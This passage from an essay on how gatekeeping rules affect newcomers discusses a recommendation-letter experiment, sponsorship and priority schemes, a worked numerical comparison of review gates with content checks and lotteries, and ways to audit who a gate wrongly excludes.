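In a later experiment in the same program, described in *Information Frictions and Skill Signaling in the Youth Labor Market*, Heller and Kessler (2024) randomly chose which of 43,409 participants could also receive a letter of recommendation. Supervisors answered a survey about each participant, covering qualities such as reliability and initiative, and software turned the answers into a letter. Participants got one only if their supervisor agreed and had rated them highly enough.

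Being sent a letter raised employment the following year by about 3 percentage points, from 70%, and added $1,349, or 4.9%, to earnings over four years. Not everyone used the letter, and Kessler estimates in Knowledge at Wharton that including one in an application has a larger effect, around 10% to 15%.

To find out why the letters worked, Heller and Kessler invited 4,000 of the young people to apply for a short job. Those in the letter group were no more likely to apply, so the letters had not simply made them more confident. Lasting gains also went mainly to people whose supervisors had rated them highly. Employers were evidently responding to the letters' content, not just to their presence.

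Kessler argues that AI doesn't weaken a recommendation the way it weakens a cover letter, because a recommendation's value comes from the former employer who stands behind it. The experiment supports this, since its letters were informative even though software wrote them. A supervisor had watched each person work, as the former colleagues had in the Swedish referral study. But the young people in the experiment didn't need to know anybody beforehand.

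Letters can still leave people out. A good worker gets no letter if the supervisor ignores the survey, and if letters became common, employers might treat a missing one as a bad sign. Heller and Kessler also found that the extra employment delayed graduation for some students, especially those with low grades. They can't rule out that wider use would help people with letters partly at the expense of those without, though they sent fewer than 9,000 letters in a city with about a million young people.

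An institution can also act as the sponsor. Heller and Kessler cite research by Stanton and Thomas on oDesk, a website for freelance work, where agencies arose because employers knew so little about newcomers. A newcomer who joins an agency can benefit from its reputation. arXiv's old rule on institutional email addresses was a weak form of sponsorship, in which a university in effect vouched for everyone who had one of its addresses. Sponsorship would be more informative if the sponsor checked each person's work, but that would require staff, and people whom no sponsor accepts would still have no one to vouch for them.

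Institutions can also reserve places for newcomers or give them priority. NIH favors early-stage investigators, and it funded a record 1,648 of them in the 2026 fiscal year, 25% above the ten-year average, according to *NIH Awards Record 1,648 Early-Career Investigator Grants, Launches Generation Discovery* (2026). Its grants overall were down by nearly 12% from the year before President Trump took office, according to *Academy Update* (2026), so grants to established researchers fell by more than the total. Early-stage investigators are new to these grants but hardly outsiders to research, and giving them priority does little for a scientist without a university post.

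### One flood under different gates

An invented example shows how some of these gates compare. Reviewers receive 900 submissions from strangers, of which 45 are good, and 100 from people they know, of which 60 are good. They have time for 200 reviews, and using a content check takes none of that time. An accurate check removes 80% of bad work and a weak one removes 20%. Both also remove 10% of good work.

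| Rule | Good submissions found | Share of good strangers read |
|---|---|---|
| Known people only | 60 | 0% |
| Known people first, then random strangers | 65 | 11% |
| Lottery over all submissions | 21 | 20% |
| Known people first, then strangers who pass the weak check | About 66 | 12% |
| Known people first, then strangers who pass the accurate check | About 79 | 43% |
| Weak check on everyone, then a lottery | About 23 | 22% |
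| Accurate check on everyone, then a lottery | About 69 | 66% |

Without a check, a lottery reaches nearly twice as many good strangers as reading known people first, but it finds 44 fewer good submissions. With the accurate check, the lottery finds only about 10 fewer. It also does better on both counts than reading known people first and then strangers at random. How much fairness to strangers conflicts with quality, if at all, therefore depends on how well the check separates good work from bad.

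The calculation for strangers is short. Let G and B be the numbers of good and bad submissions from strangers, t and f the shares of each that pass the check, and R the number of reviews left for strangers. If more submissions pass than reviewers can read,

chance that a good stranger gets a reading = t × R / (t × G + f × B).

With the accurate check, this is 0.9 × 100 / (40.5 + 171), or 43%. By the same formula, a check helps good strangers on average whenever t is greater than f, meaning it passes a larger share of good work than of bad. If AI agents learn to pass the check as often as good contributors do, the benefit disappears.

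A check's accuracy also affects whether reviewers read strangers' submissions at all. After the accurate check, 19% of the strangers' remaining submissions are good, which is above the 10% threshold in the earlier example, but after the weak check fewer than 6% are.

The check makes strangers as a whole much better off, but it can still harm one group of them. It wrongly removes four or five of the 45 good strangers. If nine of the 45 write in a second language and all the mistakes fall on them, about half of that group loses any chance of being read.

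A cap on submissions per person can work as well as a check if a few people send most of the junk. Suppose 60 strangers sent ten bad submissions each, and every other stranger sent one submission. A limit of one per person would cut the strangers' pile from 900 to 360 without removing anything good, and reviewers reading at random would reach 28% of the good submissions from strangers instead of 11%. The cap would have no effect if each submission came from a different person.

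Reserved places matter most when review time is short. If only 100 reviews were available, known people would use them all and supply 60 good submissions. Setting aside 20 of those reviews for strangers would reduce the number of good submissions to 49 without a check, or to about 52 with the accurate check.

### Finding out whom a gate excludes

Real institutions can't fill in a table like this one because they don't know how many good submissions they receive, but they can learn a good deal by keeping better records.

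| What to record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Submissions, readings and acceptances, separately for first-timers and regulars | Whether strangers fail before or after somebody reads their work |
| How each person got in, such as by a vouch or the open queue | Whether people without contacts have a route that works |
| Time until the first reply from a person | Whether strangers wait so long that they leave |
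| The reason for each refusal, and whether a person or a script made it | Which rule turns people away |
| Appeals and second attempts, with their results | How often the first decision was wrong |
| Country, language and gender, if people volunteer them | Whether refusals fall mostly on one group |

Reviewers can estimate how many rejections were wrong by judging a random sample of them without seeing the senders' names. If a gate rejected 800 submissions and reviewers find 2 good ones in a sample of 50, the best estimate is that it wrongly rejected 32. Because the sample is small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 4 to 110.

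Auditors also need to measure the share of good work that the gate rejects, which is different from the share of rejections that are wrong. The accurate check in the example rejects about 689 submissions from strangers, and fewer than 1% of these are good. A sample of 50 rejections would probably contain no good work, so the check would look almost perfect even though it rejects one in ten good submissions from strangers. A better test is to run the check on 50 pieces of work that the institution already knows to be good, including some by newcomers and second-language writers. At that error rate, it would reject about five.

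*When Hiring Becomes Agent-Mediated* (2026) compared two AI procedures for screening résumés and found that they could pass similar numbers of applications but not the same ones. Some applications that passed once did not pass when the researchers ran the same procedure again. An employer that tracks only its overall pass rate would miss both problems, but could detect them by running the same applications through twice. The résumés were artificial, so the study can't show which procedure chose better.

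Vouching rules and known-contributor lists are harder to audit because many good strangers never send anything. A project could announce in advance that one in twenty strangers, chosen at random, will skip the rule. If 900 strangers applied each month, reviewers would read 45 extra submissions a month, or 540 a year. If 5% were good, they would find about 27 good submissions a year. They could also see whether strangers' work began to improve, as curl's reports did in spring 2026.
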